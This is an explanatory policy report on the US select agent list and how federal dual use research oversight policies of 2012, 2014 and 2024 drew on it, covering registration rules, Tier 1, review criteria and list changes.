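# The Select Agent List in US Policies on Dual Use and Pandemic Pathogen Research, 2012 to 2026

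## What the select agent list is and how it differs from research oversight

The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) controls who in the United States may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, which regulators call select agents. Two agencies run it jointly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), handles agents that cause disease in people. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture (USDA), handles those that threaten animals and plants. The program's *About Us* page, which carries statistics for 2024, gives the current total as 63 agents and toxins. Its printable list, *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins*, is dated January 14, 2025.

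From 2012, federal research policies also used the list to decide which experiments needed extra review. They drew on fifteen of its agents at first, then in 2024 on the whole list and more, until a policy of July 2026 dropped agent lists altogether. Congress had asked for a list of materials, whereas research policies are concerned with experiments.

The select agent list originated with a 1995 case in which a microbiologist bought three vials of *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium, by misrepresenting their purpose and was convicted of mail and wire fraud. Congress responded with section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required HHS to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. Congress tightened the rules after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The USA PATRIOT Act of that year barred certain categories of people from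 possessing select agents, and the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended federal control from transfers to possession and use. The program has run in its present form since 2003.

### The four parts of the list

The list has several parts because it is based on two statutes. One requires HHS to list threats to public health, and the other, the Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002, requires USDA to list threats to animals, plants and their products. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins* page uses the term "overlap agents" for those that endanger both people and animals, and CDC and APHIS share responsibility for them. USDA divides its agents between a veterinary list and a plant list. The counts below follow the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List*. Tier 1 is the subset under stricter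 security rules.

| Part of the list | Entries | Tier 1 entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS | 36 | 9 | Ebolavirus, smallpox virus, ricin |
| Overlap | 8 | 4 | *Bacillus anthracis* (anthrax), Nipah virus |
| USDA veterinary | 13 | 2 | Foot-and-mouth disease virus, African swine fever virus |
| USDA plant | 6 | 0 | *Ralstonia solanacearum*, *Xanthomonas oryzae* |

The total depends partly on how agents and toxins are grouped, since five staphylococcal toxins share one entry while five South American hemorrhagic fever viruses have one each. It also changes over time, and was 67 in an archived version of the Federal Select Agent Program's overview from December 2020. The HHS regulations, published online in the eCFR as *Select Agents and Toxins*, also cover genetically modified forms of listed agents and any nucleic acids that can produce infectious forms of a listed virus.

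The U.S. Code requires the HHS Secretary, when deciding which agents to list, to consider how exposure to an agent affects human health, how contagious it is and by what routes it reaches people, and whether effective drugs and vaccines against it exist. The Secretary must also consult other federal departments and outside scientific experts. USDA's criteria, as reproduced by FindLaw, include how an agent affects the health of animals or plants and how it affects farmers' ability to produce and sell what comes from them. None of these criteria covers what an experiment might turn an agent into, although a catch-all clause in the HHS statute lets the Secretary add others.

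Adding or removing an agent requires changing the regulations. The department publishes a proposal, collects public comments and then issues a final rule. The statute requires HHS to review and republish its list every two years, "or more often as needed," but a review can take far longer. CDC (2020) opened one in March 2020, noting that it had begun within two years of the end of the last. The proposal, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), appeared on January 30, 2024, under a 2020 docket number. USDA published a parallel proposal the same day. The public had until April 1 to comment, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS/USDA Notices of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024). The final HHS rule (Federal Register, 2024) and its USDA counterpart (summarized in Justia's *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service December 17, 2024*, 2024) came out that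 December, four years and nine months after the opening notice. HHS can move faster. In November 2021, while that review was still open, it added laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS virus and SARS-CoV-2.

### What the regulations require of a holder

Possessing, using or transferring a select agent requires a certificate of registration. Some exemptions exist, mainly for diagnostic laboratories and licensed medical products. The certificate covers one physical location, named agents and named activities, and it lasts at most three years. A registered institution (an "entity" in the regulations) must appoint a Responsible Official who is accountable for compliance, write plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and rehearse those plans every year. It needs approval before it changes anything on the certificate, including personnel.

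A person must pass a security risk assessment before getting access to select agents. The FBI checks electronic records to see whether the person is a "restricted person" under the U.S. Code. The category includes people with a conviction or pending indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, and most nationals of countries that the Secretary of State has designated as supporters of terrorism. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held approval, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report. The FBI identified 18 restricted persons that year, and the program refused them access.

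The program must authorize transfers in advance, and the recipient must usually already be registered for that agent. An authorization expires after 30 days. The recipient must report the package's arrival within two business days, and must notify the program immediately if the package is more than 48 hours late. The program approved 231 transfers in 2024.

Inspectors may arrive without notice. They made 196 inspections in 2024, when 230 entities were registered. In its summary for 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 164 final inspection reports. The program did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024, but it notified the FBI of 14 matters for possible investigation.

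Violating the select agent rules can bring a civil fine of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution. Knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration carries up to five years in prison, as does transferring one to a person the sender knows, or has reason to believe, is unregistered. For a restricted person, the maximum is ten years. These offenses apply only to listed agents, so changing the list changes what counts as a crime. A separate provision, which also covers unlisted agents, makes it a crime to knowingly possess any biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.

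The program reports no confirmed theft from a registered entity since 2003, and no deaths among laboratory workers. That is a good record for a system meant to secure agents and keep them from people who would misuse them. But it is little evidence of whether the experiments in those laboratories were wise, because inspectors mostly do not judge that.

### Tier 1

For its first decade the program had no formal top tier. The White House's *Executive Order 13546* (2010) found that the absence of clearly defined, risk-based security measures had raised concern, and that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage scientists from legitimate work. An accompanying White House fact sheet, *Executive Order on Optimizing the Security of Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, cited the growth since 2001 in facilities for this research and what had been learned about the sender of the anthrax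 letters. The FBI had concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory with authorized access to the bacterium.

President Obama ordered the two departments to designate a Tier 1 and to consider shortening the whole list. Tier 1 is for the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and could, if misused, kill on a large scale or do devastating damage to the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. CDC (2012) added the tier to the HHS regulations in October 2012, in the same rule that added the SARS virus and two hemorrhagic fever viruses to the list.

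An entity that holds a Tier 1 agent must assess the suitability of staff before giving them access, monitor them afterwards, and have procedures for colleagues to report worrying behavior. It needs at least three security barriers and an intrusion alarm. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must hold an intruder until they do. The rules for smallpox virus are stricter still, and include a fourth barrier and Top Secret clearances for anyone with unescorted access.

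Fifteen entries are now in Tier 1, though they are not the same fifteen agents that the 2012 research policy listed. The tier is based on how attractive an agent is to someone who means harm, which explains some surprising absences. Reconstructed 1918 influenza virus and the original SARS virus are both select agents that can spread from person to person, yet neither is in Tier 1. A ranking by the damage an accident or an ill-judged experiment could do might look different.

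### Strains, small amounts and restricted experiments

The select agent regulations exclude several variants of listed agents, such as Clade II monkeypox virus and low-pathogenic strains of avian influenza, provided the holder can show that the material belongs to the excluded group. A laboratory can also apply to exclude an attenuated strain, meaning one weakened so that it causes little or no disease, by submitting scientific evidence that the strain poses no severe threat. The full regulations apply again if anyone manipulates the strain in a way that restores or enhances its virulence.

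Most of the rules exempt small amounts of toxins. A principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a project) may hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin without coming under them. Anyone passing on such an amount must still check and document who the recipient is and why they have a legitimate need for it. Once an entity has registered for a toxin, however, it must follow the rules for any amount it holds.

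So far everything turns on what a laboratory holds. The regulations do contain one provision about what it does. Under the heading of "restricted experiments," they forbid certain work unless the program has approved it, and they forbid possession of the products as well. The HHS version covers three kinds of experiment:

- giving a select agent resistance to a drug, where the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and where the change could compromise control of the disease;
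- making DNA that contains the genes for producing the most potent select toxins;
- creating hybrids of the SARS virus and SARS-CoV-2 that carry virulence factors from one to the other.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Restricted Experiments Guidance* identifies equivalent provisions in both sets of USDA rules. The plant version refers to resistance to chemicals. The restricted experiment provisions are the closest the regulations come to research oversight, and they are narrow. For instance, the HHS list of restricted experiments does not include making a listed virus more transmissible.

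### Dual use research of concern

Dual use research of concern (DURC) is life sciences research whose results someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to cause significant harm to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The results may be a new strain or knowledge, such as a finding about what makes a pathogen spread. Knowledge is hard to regulate as if it were a material. A registered laboratory can lock up its cultures, and the restricted experiments rule can stop it from keeping an unapproved product, but neither measure controls a finding once it is published.

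Federal oversight of DURC therefore developed separately. Kuiken (2024), in *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a report for Congress, treats FSAP as one part of a larger system that also includes a federal biosafety manual and the National Institutes of Health guidelines. The research policies of 2012, 2014, 2024 and 2026 are also part of that system, but they differ from the select agent regulations in both subject and legal force. The regulations bind every holder, whoever pays for the work. The policies operate mainly as conditions on federal money. An institution that accepts a grant agrees to have certain experiments reviewed and can lose the funding if it breaks the agreement, but skipping a DURC review is not in itself a crime. Under the 2014 policy, an institution that took federal money for life sciences also had to review its privately funded work on the fifteen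 agents.

A policy that uses the select agent list has a clear starting point, since a laboratory generally knows whether it holds a select agent. But the policy also depends on criteria that Congress wrote for another purpose, and on a review schedule under which a two-year review can last nearly five years.

A university laboratory that runs on federal grants and keeps *Yersinia pestis* in a freezer must follow the select agent regulations in full, from the FBI checks to the three barriers, even when it has no experiment planned. Research policies don't yet apply, because there is no study to review. If a scientist there proposes a federally funded study that could make the bacterium resistant to a drug doctors rely on to treat plague, both systems apply. The select agent program may have to approve the study as a restricted experiment, and the university has to assess it as possible DURC.

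Suppose a researcher has a federal grant to study an influenza virus that is not on the list, and the work could produce a version capable of causing a pandemic. The laboratory needs no certificate to hold the virus. The 2012 and 2014 policies would not have covered the study either, because the virus was not among their fifteen agents. The 2024 and 2026 policies do cover it, because of what the experiment could produce. If the researcher moves the project to a company that receives no federal money, neither the select agent rules nor the research policies apply, because the starting virus is still unlisted and an agency has no grant to attach conditions to.

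## The fifteen agents of the 2012 and 2014 policies

The first of the research policies came out of a dispute over influenza. In 2011 two teams with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) submitted papers to *Nature* and *Science* on H5N1, a bird flu virus. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one team at the University of Wisconsin, and Ron Fouchier the other at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands. Both teams had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, a standard animal model for human influenza. The director of the NIH institute that funded the work told the Senate in written testimony that there had been about 600 confirmed human cases of H5N1 since 2003, nearly 60 percent of them fatal (Fauci 2012, *Dual Use Research of Concern*). Almost all of those people had caught the virus from birds. The fear was that a strain might spread easily among people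 and kill at anywhere near that rate.

Staff at Fauci's institute thought the papers might be DURC and passed them to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government. In late 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Patterson (2012), in *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a set of slides by an NIH official, called this recommendation unprecedented. Leading H5N1 researchers announced a voluntary pause in January 2012. In March the board reviewed revised versions and voted unanimously to publish the Wisconsin paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the Dutch one after some further changes.

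Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, explained the reversal at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, published as *Biological Security* (2012). He said a classified briefing had given many members the impression that publishing the papers would add little to the risk of misuse, while withholding them could have undesirable political consequences. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter to NIH that the board had been looking for a way out of a difficult situation. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity center at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, told the senators that he still opposed publishing the Dutch paper.

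The timing of the review mattered more for research oversight than the vote did. Highly pathogenic avian influenza was already a select agent, and inspectors had visited both laboratories several times and found their biosafety and biosecurity practices in order. Yet the board did not see the work until the experiments were over and the papers written. Keim said that if he could do it again, he would want a dual use review much earlier.

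### The policy of March 2012

*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* is dated March 29, 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting on the papers. It gave duties to federal agencies that conduct or fund life sciences research. NIH and CDC already reviewed studies by their own staff, according to CIDRAP's news report *US debuts life sciences dual-use research policy*. The policy extended review to federally funded work at universities and to other agencies, including the Department of Defense.

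Each agency had to review its current and proposed unclassified projects, identify those within the policy's scope, and decide which were DURC. For each DURC project, it had to weigh the risks and benefits and work out a risk mitigation plan with the researcher or institution. A plan might change the experiment's design, add safety measures, or settle how and when to publish. If the plan was not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redactions, classify the research, or refuse or end the funding. Where it could not change the terms of an existing grant, it had to ask the institution to cooperate voluntarily.

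### The fifteen agents

The 2012 policy covered a project only if it involved one of fifteen agents and toxins, and the 2014 policy used the same list. The table shows each one's status under the select agent regulations and whether it entered Tier 1 in October 2012.

| Agent or toxin | Disease or effect | Part of the select agent list | Tier 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly pathogenic avian influenza virus | Bird flu | USDA veterinary | No |
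| *Bacillus anthracis* | Anthrax | Overlap | Yes |
| Botulinum neurotoxin | Botulism | HHS | Yes |
| *Burkholderia mallei* | Glanders | Overlap | Yes |
| *Burkholderia pseudomallei* | Melioidosis | Overlap | Yes |
| Ebola virus | Hemorrhagic fever | HHS | Yes |
| Foot-and-mouth disease virus | Livestock disease | USDA veterinary | Yes |
| *Francisella tularensis* | Tularemia | HHS | Yes |
| Marburg virus | Hemorrhagic fever | HHS | Yes |
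| Reconstructed 1918 influenza virus | Pandemic influenza | HHS | No |
| Rinderpest virus | Cattle plague | USDA veterinary | Yes |
| Toxin-producing strains of *Clostridium botulinum* | Botulism | HHS | Yes |
| Variola major virus | Smallpox | HHS | Yes |
| Variola minor virus | Milder smallpox | HHS | Yes |
| *Yersinia pestis* | Plague | HHS | Yes |

All fifteen agents were on the select agent list. A footnote in the 2012 policy describes them as agents that the select agent program regulates, and NIH's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), a set of official answers to common questions, confirms this for each one. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Bayha, 2013), a set of slides from an NIH official, calls them a subset of the regulated agents. The fifteen included none of USDA's plant pathogens, even though the policy's definition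 of DURC mentions threats to crops.

Thirteen of the fifteen agents were in Tier 1, all except the two influenza entries. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) put eleven HHS and overlap agents in the tier, all of which were among the fifteen. USDA placed the other two there, foot-and-mouth disease virus and rinderpest virus.

The 2012 policy describes its fifteen agents as those with the "greatest risk of deliberate misuse" and the most potential for catastrophic harm, almost the same words that President Obama's 2010 order had used to define Tier 1. Officials may have worked from a draft of Tier 1, since HHS had asked for comments on a tiered list in October 2011 and finished it six months after the research policy appeared. This is a guess, because the policy never mentions Tier 1, and neither Patterson's slide on the reasons for the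 scope nor NIH's answers describe the fifteen as derived from it. The H5N1 dispute may explain why the two influenza viruses were included, but the policy does not give reasons for individual agents.

### The seven outcomes and the three-step test

Working with a listed agent did not make a project DURC. The study also had to produce, aim to produce, or be reasonably likely to produce at least one of seven experimental outcomes. The government adapted these from the advisory board's earlier list of experiments that deserved special attention:

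1. making the agent or toxin more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine, without a clinical or agricultural justification;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or helping it evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing the hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a host population more susceptible to it;
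7. creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent that is itself among the fifteen.

Reviewers therefore first asked whether the research used a listed agent. If it did, they asked whether it could lead to one of the seven outcomes and, if so, whether it met the definition of DURC. The last question required the most judgment, since reviewers had to estimate how directly someone could misuse the results and how much harm would follow.

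Suppose a laboratory adapts Ebola virus to infect mice so that it can test drugs in them. The virus is on the list and the work changes its host range, so the project passes the first two steps. Reviewers might still decide that a mouse-adapted virus would give an attacker little help, in which case the project would not be DURC.

### What the 2014 policy asked of institutions

The 2012 policy gave universities few formal duties of their own. In February 2013 the government published a draft policy that would give them more, the *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use*, which covered the same agents and outcomes as the 2012 policy. The government asked the public sixteen questions about the draft and received 38 responses. It released the final version under the same title on September 24, 2014, and the policy took effect a year later. The White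 House's *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise* cited a recent series of accidents at American laboratories as a reason for stronger oversight.

Review now began with the principal investigator, who had to notify the university's institutional review entity (IRE) of any research with a listed agent. The IRE needed at least five members and could be an existing biosafety committee or an outside body, including a commercial one. The draft had asked investigators only to say whether they used a listed agent. The final policy also made them give a first opinion on the seven outcomes, and the IRE then checked that opinion. Most people who commented on this change supported it, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014). Four comments opposed it, on the grounds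 that the judgment was subjective or that investigators lacked the expertise.

If the IRE found that none of the outcomes applied, the review stopped, though the investigator had to keep watching for changes. If at least one applied, the IRE decided whether the research met the definition of DURC. The institution then had 30 days from the end of the review to tell the funding agency whether it did. If it did, the institution had 90 days to submit a draft risk mitigation plan, and the agency had 60 days to finalize it. The research was not supposed to go ahead without an approved plan, and the IRE had to review the plan at least once a year.

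An institution that broke the rules could lose funding for the project and for its other life sciences research. NIH received the notices about privately funded work with the fifteen agents and passed them to a suitable agency. Institutions with no federal life sciences funding were strongly encouraged, but not required, to do something similar.

### Departures from the select agent regulations

The policies took their agents from the select agent list but did not adopt all of its exemptions. The 2013 draft and the 2014 policy set no minimum amount for botulinum neurotoxin, so a laboratory that held too little to need registration still had to submit its research for review. This made sense because the policies were about knowledge, and a finding about how to make a toxin more harmful doesn't depend on how much of it the laboratory keeps.

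For weakened strains, however, the government followed the select agent regulations closely. The 2014 policy applied only to non-attenuated forms of the fifteen agents, and it defined attenuation by reference to the select agent program's list of excluded strains. A strain that a laboratory considered harmless was therefore still covered unless the program had excluded it.

The risk of this exemption is that an experiment might make an excluded strain dangerous again. Stony Brook University's *DURC Frequently Asked Questions* qualified the exemption for research that would manipulate an excluded strain. Five public comments on the draft had suggested considering attenuated forms for review if there was enough reason.

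The seventh outcome covered reconstructing an extinct agent only if that agent was already on the list, which in practice meant smallpox, rinderpest and 1918 influenza.

The select agent program had no role in enforcing any of this. Responsibility lay with the institutions and the agencies that funded them.

### What the first reviews found

Fauci's institute surveyed its portfolio within a month of the 2012 policy, and he reported the results at the Senate hearing on April 26. The institute found no DURC in 404 projects and 147 manuscripts by its own scientists. It designated ten of 381 outside grants and contracts as DURC, or about 2.6 percent. Seven of the ten concerned influenza, and one each concerned anthrax, plague and botulism.

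The only influenza viruses on the list were the two that never entered Tier 1, so a policy limited to the final Tier 1 would have missed the seven influenza projects among the first ten. The 2.6 percent figure does not show how often work on the fifteen agents turned out to be DURC, because Fauci did not say how many of the 381 awards involved a listed agent.

At the same hearing, Daniel Gerstein of the Department of Homeland Security gave figures from a separate internal review that predated the policy. His department reviewed about 225 projects a year and placed five to ten in its highest category of concern. Its reviewers used the advisory board's seven experiments but also considered compliance with arms control treaties, so these figures were not counts of DURC.

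Inglesby urged NIH to publish an anonymous account of the ten cases, so that other scientists could learn what had caused concern and how the agency had responded. The policy required agencies to report only to the President's homeland security adviser, first within 60 and 90 days and then twice a year, with projects counted by agent and type of experiment. It did not require them to publish these reports, and no later tally comparable to Fauci's seems to be public. That makes it hard to judge how well the policy worked over the following decade.

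### The argument over a short list

The government recognized that DURC could involve agents other than the fifteen. The 2014 policy notes that research outside its scope may also be DURC and allows institutions to review it, but without federal oversight of those additional reviews. NIH's guidance page *Dual-Use Research* also acknowledges that an agent not on the select agent list could well raise dual use concerns.

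The policies left out even the original SARS virus, which CDC added to the select agent list in October 2012. CDC cited more than 8,000 cases and 774 deaths in the 2002–2003 outbreak, as well as at least 13 infections linked to laboratories. It also noted that people probably had little immunity and that no vaccine or proven treatment existed. The government kept the same fifteen agents when it issued the institutional policy in 2014, so a federally funded study that might make the SARS virus more transmissible would not have needed review under either DURC policy. A separate HHS framework in 2017 covered some research on pandemic pathogens, but the list of fifteen did not change.

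The government defended the limited scope by saying that most institutions had never done this kind of review. It chose to begin with what the 2014 policy calls a "well-defined subset" of research, learn from experience, and then consider adding agents or outcomes. The Office of Science and Technology Policy reported that, of the 18 comments on whether to widen the scope, eleven favored keeping or narrowing it and seven favored expanding it. Eight warned that a wider scope would harm research. One institution, however, already reviewed all its recombinant DNA work and all research in its high-containment laboratories for dual use concerns, and it expected no extra burden.

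One comment proposed dropping the agent list and reviewing any research that could lead to one of the seven outcomes, much like the approach the government adopted in 2026. This would have closed the SARS gap, but it would also have removed the only part of the test with a simple yes-or-no answer. Every life scientist at a covered institution would have had to judge whether an experiment might, for example, make a host more susceptible to disease, and some commenters already doubted that investigators or review committees had the expertise to do this consistently.

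The short list was a reasonable starting point. It gave inexperienced committees a manageable number of cases, and it covered the kind of influenza research that had prompted the policy. The case for it weakened the longer it went unchanged. Patterson had told university administrators in June 2012 that the scope might need adjusting once agencies had some experience, and the 2014 policy made a similar commitment. The government did not issue a policy with a wider scope until May 2024.

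## The 2024 policy and its Category 1

The pressure to widen the list came largely from a separate debate about pandemic pathogens. Since 2017, HHS had run its own review of proposed research on these pathogens. According to *Public Health Preparedness* (Government Accountability Office, 2023), funding agencies had to refer a proposal to HHS if they could reasonably expect it to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen." A university could therefore face one federal policy for the fifteen agents and another for pandemic pathogens.

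In January 2020 HHS asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the panel that had reviewed the H5N1 papers, to evaluate both. The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the work until February 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. The board's draft report, *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science* (2023), made 13 recommendations when it appeared in January 2023. The American Society for Microbiology (2023) welcomed the board's work that month. NIH posted the final version on March 6 (*Statement on the Final Report of the National Science Advisory Board*, 2023).

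In December 2022, Congress gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) one year to review federal policies on research with enhanced pathogens of pandemic potential, and to establish or update a policy of its own (42 U.S.C. § 6627). A letter from the Senate health committee (HELP) to OSTP's director gave the deadline as December 29, 2023. OSTP was still seeking comments that autumn through its *Request for Information; Potential Changes to the Policies for Oversight* (2023). *White House seeks input on tightening rules for risky pathogen research* (2023), a news story reposted on the blog Awesome Capital, reported fears that the board's proposals would hamper routine public health studies, and said the White House was looking for ways to narrow the proposals.

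OSTP issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* on May 6, 2024, more than four months late. It was due to take effect in May 2025, the same month an executive order called for its replacement. The policy merged the 2012 and 2014 DURC policies with the 2017 framework and sorted the research they had covered into two categories. Category 1 is DURC with listed agents, and Category 2 is research that could produce or use an especially dangerous pandemic pathogen.

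The statute concerned pandemic pathogens, so it explains Category 2 better than it explains the longer list of agents for DURC. The *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024), published the same day as the policy, gives the government's reasons for the longer list. The government reasoned that more agents than the original fifteen could damage health, agriculture or security if manipulated in certain ways. It added plant pathogens because it now wanted a coordinated approach to threats to people, animals and plants.

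### Which agents Category 1 covers

Category 1 keeps the three-step test of the earlier policies: a listed agent, a named outcome, and a judgment that the work is DURC. The change is mostly in the first step. Section 4.1.1 of the 2024 policy brings in:

- every select agent and toxin on the HHS and USDA lists;
- every pathogen in Risk Group 4 of the NIH Guidelines, the federal safety rules for work with recombinant and synthetic DNA;
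- most pathogens in Risk Group 3;
- agents that affect people and have no Risk Group, if the federal biosafety manual recommends handling them at biosafety level 3 or 4;
- any agent that OSTP adds when it updates the guidance.

Risk Groups rank agents by the danger they pose to people. In Kuiken's summary of the top two groups, Risk Group 4 agents are likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which treatment or prevention is not usually available. Risk Group 3 agents can also cause serious or lethal disease, but treatment or prevention may exist, and the danger to the wider community is lower. Biosafety levels describe the laboratory and run from 1 to 4 as containment gets stricter. If a newly discovered or hybrid agent has neither a Risk Group nor a recommended biosafety level, the institution has to assess it and choose a level, and the agent is added to the list if that level is 3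 or 4.

The exceptions in Risk Group 3 include some of the most heavily studied pathogens in the world. The policy leaves out HIV and two related groups of viruses, the tuberculosis bacterium and its cattle relative *Mycobacterium bovis*, vesicular stomatitis virus, and the fungi that cause valley fever and histoplasmosis. It also leaves out Clade II monkeypox virus, unless it carries virulence factors from the more dangerous Clade I.

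According to the guidance, several safeguards would generally limit the harm if someone misused results from research on these pathogens. For example, several classes of drugs may work against them in different ways, or they may be hard to grow or modify. This reasoning is weakest for drug resistance, which is one of the outcomes the policy is meant to catch. Exempting a pathogen because good drugs exist makes sense only if an experiment is unlikely to defeat several classes of them at once. The government did not say which reasons applied to which pathogens, so it is hard to tell how much the available drugs influenced its decision on tuberculosis.

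### Counting the checklist

Appendix C of the guidance is a 92-line checklist of these rules. Select agents account for 68 of the lines.

| Source | Lines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| HHS select agents | 36 | Lassa fever virus, ricin |
| Overlap select agents | 11 | Nipah virus, three *Brucella* species |
| USDA veterinary select agents | 14 | Newcastle disease virus |
| USDA plant select agents | 7 | *Ralstonia solanacearum* |
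| Other Risk Group 4 pathogens | 3 | Herpes B virus |
| Other Risk Group 3 pathogens | 19 | SARS-CoV-2, West Nile virus |
| Other | 2 | Excluded strains that regain their virulence |

The 2024 policy still covers all fifteen agents from the earlier policies and adds 53 select agent entries to DURC oversight, including the original SARS virus. The related MERS and SARS-CoV-2 viruses are not select agents, but the policy covers them as Risk Group 3 pathogens.

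The number of lines is only a rough measure of scope, because one line covers seven species of *Rickettsia* and another covers hemorrhagic fever viruses "as yet undefined." The policy describes the checklist as complete, yet it does not name the unranked agents that qualify through the biosafety manual. North Dakota State University tried to list those agents in its *DURC/PEPP Category 1 Agent List*, which has more than forty entries for them, nearly all obscure animal or insect-borne viruses.

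NDSU reads the 2024 policy as covering toxins in any quantity. The 2014 policy had already set no minimum for botulinum neurotoxin. On this reading, the 2024 policy also sets none for ricin, tetrodotoxin and several other toxins that many laboratories keep in amounts too small to require registration.

### Nine outcomes and a judgment

The second step uses nine experimental outcomes in place of seven:

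1. making a pathogen more transmissible within or between host species;
2. making a pathogen more virulent, or giving virulence to a harmless organism;
3. making a known toxin more toxic, or producing a new one;
4. making a pathogen or toxin more stable in the environment or easier to disseminate;
5. changing the hosts or tissues it can affect;
6. making a human or animal pathogen or toxin harder to detect with standard tests;
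7. making a pathogen or toxin more resistant to medical or veterinary treatment or prevention;
8. altering a human or animal pathogen or toxin so that existing immunity works less well;
9. making a host population more susceptible.

Much of this is the old list divided more finely, but some of the changes are substantive. The earlier policies exempted work that disrupted immunity if it had a clinical or agricultural justification, and the new wording does not. The guidance limits outcomes six, seven and eight to human and animal agents. A study that made a listed plant pathogen resistant to a chemical treatment could therefore need the select agent program's approval as a restricted experiment, even though it would not match the resistance outcome in Category 1.

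The 2024 policy moves the reconstruction of extinct agents to Category 2, which covers only pathogens that could cause a human pandemic. That seems to leave out rinderpest, an eradicated cattle virus. Recreating it matched an outcome under the 2014 policy, but recreating it alone no longer clearly matches one in either category. The select agent regulations still apply to the virus.

An outcome counts if it is "reasonably anticipated," which the 2024 policy defines as meaning that relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. They need not be confident that it will happen, but the policy excludes outcomes that are technically possible yet highly unlikely.

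The third step is the DURC assessment, which uses a definition of DURC close to the old one. A project can produce one of the nine outcomes and still fall outside Category 1. The guidance gives the example of a hypothetical project on yellow fever virus, which is in Risk Group 3. One part would study how the virus might escape immunity from the existing vaccine, and the guidance places that part in Category 1. Another part would study resistance to drugs still in development. Reviewers might place that part outside Category 1, because yellow fever has no approved drug that resistance could make ineffective.

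Review works much as it did under the 2014 policy. The scientist flags possible Category 1 work in the grant proposal, and the university's IRE checks it if the agency is considering funding the project. The government also said it would not fund research in either category in China, Russia, Iran or four other countries, except in exceptional circumstances.

### Borrowing the list without the law

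Footnote 14 to Section 4.1.1 of the 2024 policy states that using the select agent lists "does not indicate, suggest, or imply any regulatory link" between the program and the policy. The policy also gives the program no new powers or duties.

In practice, the policy still draws on the select agent program. Agencies may rely on the program's inspections as evidence that a laboratory doing Category 1 or 2 work is safe. Where a pathogen is both a select agent and in Risk Group 3 or 4, the guidance gives the program's strain exclusions priority over those in the NIH Guidelines. A weakened strain that the program has excluded is therefore normally outside Category 1, just as it was outside the 2014 policy. The main risk of this exemption is that an excluded strain could recover virulence at or near its natural level, and the checklist now has a line to address that.

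The 2024 policy refers to the lists in the regulations, so Category 1 changes whenever CDC or USDA changes them. The earlier policies used a fixed list. The guidance warns users that the checklist may fall out of date and advises them to consult the original sources.

### The five agents removed in January 2025

The select agent list changed before the 2024 policy took effect. The final rules of December 2024 removed five agents from the list on January 16, 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). The five were three species of *Brucella*, African horse sickness virus, and the plant pathogen *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*. Their removal reduced the list from 68 entries to the present 63.

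*Brucella* causes brucellosis, a disease of livestock and wildlife that people can catch. CDC removed *B. abortus*, *B. melitensis* and *B. suis* because the disease seldom kills people, rarely spreads between them and responds to antibiotics. All 37 comments CDC received on the question favored removal. Many came from animal health and livestock groups, which argued that the select agent rules were holding back work on vaccines and diagnostic tests. USDA agreed about the burden on research in APHIS's parallel rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024).

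All three species nevertheless stayed in Category 1, because *Brucella* is also in Risk Group 3. An appendix for investigators at Texas A&M (2025) reproduces the NIH entry as "Brucella including B. abortus, B. canis, B. suis." The entry does not name *B. melitensis*, but "including" suggests that it covers the whole genus, and the government's checklist has a separate line that reads only "Brucella." A laboratory could now keep the bacteria without registration or FBI checks, but a federally funded experiment that might make them more virulent would still need a dual use review. With the program's exclusions gone, whether a strain was exempt would depend on the NIH Guidelines.

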